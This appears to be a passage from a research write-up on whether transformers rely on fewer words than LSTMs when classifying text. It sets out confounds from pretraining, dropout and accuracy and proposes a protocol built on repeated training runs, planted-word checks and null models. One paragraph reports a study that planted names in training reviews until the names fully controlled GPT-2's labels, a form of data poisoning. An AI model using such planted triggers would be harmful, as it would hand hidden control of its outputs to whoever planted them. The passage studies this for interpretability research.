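Published comparisons of LSTMs with BERT confound architecture with pretraining. In the planted-word study, the LSTM started from ready-made word vectors and BERT from a fully pretrained network. On ordinary SST2 sentences, the LSTM's accuracy was 87.8 per cent and BERT's was 93.1 per cent. Even BERT and ModernBERT differ in size, position encoding and pretraining data, so the difference Kamp and colleagues found between them has at least three possible causes.

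Pretraining alone may change how many words a label depends on. Zafar and colleagues deleted tokens in order of their SHAP scores and recorded the percentage they had to delete before the label changed. BERT and RoBERTa have essentially the same architecture.

| Dataset | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 10% | 19% |
| SST2 | 22% | 25% |
| Biographies, by profession | 15% | 15% |
| Financial headlines | 60% | 54% |

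On IMDB, RoBERTa needed almost twice as many deletions. If RoBERTa had been a new architecture, readers could easily have taken this as evidence that it uses more of the text. The gap nearly disappears on two of the other three datasets and reverses on the third. The counts are upper limits on the true values and come from one network each, so the IMDB gap may be partly due to chance.

Small changes in the training data can matter as much as a change of architecture. When Eshuijs and colleagues planted names in 0.3 per cent of the training reviews, the names misled GPT-2 in some cases. With names in 1 per cent, GPT-2 got every review with a misleading name wrong. Its architecture was the same, but its reliance on a name went from partial to almost complete.

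Training methods have similar effects. Chalasani and colleagues found that adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network, raised the Gini index of classifiers for images and tabular data. In a 2016 study, Li and colleagues found that dropout spread importance over more entries of the word vectors, and it may also spread importance over more words. Developers often use different dropout rates for LSTMs and transformers because the two work best at different rates. Giving both the same rate removes one difference but may leave one network poorly trained, so it's safer to run the comparison both with a shared rate and with each network's best rate.

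Accuracy causes the same dilemma. A more accurate network may rely on fewer words because the words it uses are more informative, and this could be how the architecture affects concentration. Stopping the better network's training early would equalise accuracy, but it would also mean comparing a fully trained network with a partly trained one. Using only texts that both networks label correctly does not change the training, but those texts are probably easier and may contain more obvious evidence. A gap in concentration that appears under only one of these procedures is weak evidence about architecture.

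### A protocol

The following design would test whether transformers rely on fewer words than LSTMs when classifying reviews. It combines checks from the studies above with a few that address those studies' weaknesses.

1. Before training, choose the smallest gap that would matter. One reasonable choice is a 20 per cent difference in the effective number of words, which is a difference of 0.18 nats in entropy.
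2. Give both architectures the same training texts, the same division into words, the same initial word vectors and a similar number of weights. Train both from scratch, or pretrain both on the same text. Spend the same number of trial runs on choosing the settings of each, and repeat the comparison with a common dropout rate.
3. Train at least ten copies of each, with new initial weights and a new order of texts every time. Average the index over texts within each copy, and treat each copy as one observation.
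4. Train extra networks on planted texts in which no other word predicts the label. In some, let one planted word decide it. In others, let the majority of five decide it. Put the words at the beginning, in the middle and at the end.
5. Use three methods that work in different ways, such as erasure, sampled Shapley values and integrated gradients with a mask or average baseline. Score the raw difference between the labels, add up word pieces, and leave out markers and the first token for both architectures. Run the sampling twice to see how much of the total is noise.
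6. Report the effective number from entropy, the top-1 and top-3 shares, and the level. For the same texts, report the smallest sufficient set and the smallest flipping set that one search procedure finds, with the same threshold for both architectures.
7. Repeat everything on at least three datasets, including one with short texts and one with long texts.

The number of copies follows from simple arithmetic. A permutation test reassigns the trained networks to the two architectures in every possible way and asks how often the gap is as large as the real one. Three copies of each allow only 20 assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and no result could pass the usual threshold of 0.05. Five copies allow 252 assignments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap Δ when copies vary with a standard deviation σ, one needs roughly

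n = 16 (σ/Δ)²

copies of each architecture. In the invented example above, σ is about 2.3, so detecting a gap of two words would take about 21 copies of each. Ten is enough for a first estimate of σ, which then shows whether the study needs more.

The planted texts test the methods before the real comparison. The correct effective number depends on the method, but it should be higher when five words decide the label than when one does, and it should be about the same for both architectures under the same rule. A method that fails either check should not be used for the comparison, even if it ranks the planted words perfectly.

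Three kinds of null model show how large a gap in concentration can arise without any difference in reliance. Networks trained on random labels, as in the experiment of Kamp and colleagues, show how concentrated the scores are when there is nothing to learn. Networks with entirely random weights show how concentrated the architecture and scoring method make the scores before training. An LSTM trained to reproduce a transformer's output probabilities, on full texts and on texts with words removed, should rely on the same words as the transformer if it copies those outputs closely. If the transformer's scores are still more concentrated, the gap comes from the scoring method rather than from a difference in how the two models classify the text.

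A result would support a difference between architectures if, on all the datasets, every method that passed the planted-word checks gave a gap in the same direction, larger than the chosen minimum and clearly larger than in the null models. At least one of the two counts, the size of the sufficient set or the size of the flipping set, should agree as well. If transformers had smaller sufficient sets but larger flipping sets, the finding would be that they make more use of redundant evidence, which is more specific than relying on fewer words.

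A result counts against a difference if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within the chosen minimum of zero. A p-value above 0.05 is not enough, because it can also result from testing too few copies. If the methods give gaps in opposite directions, or the gap disappears when both architectures have the same pretraining, the scores are not evidence that one architecture relies on fewer words than the other, though they may still be useful for examining particular classifiers.
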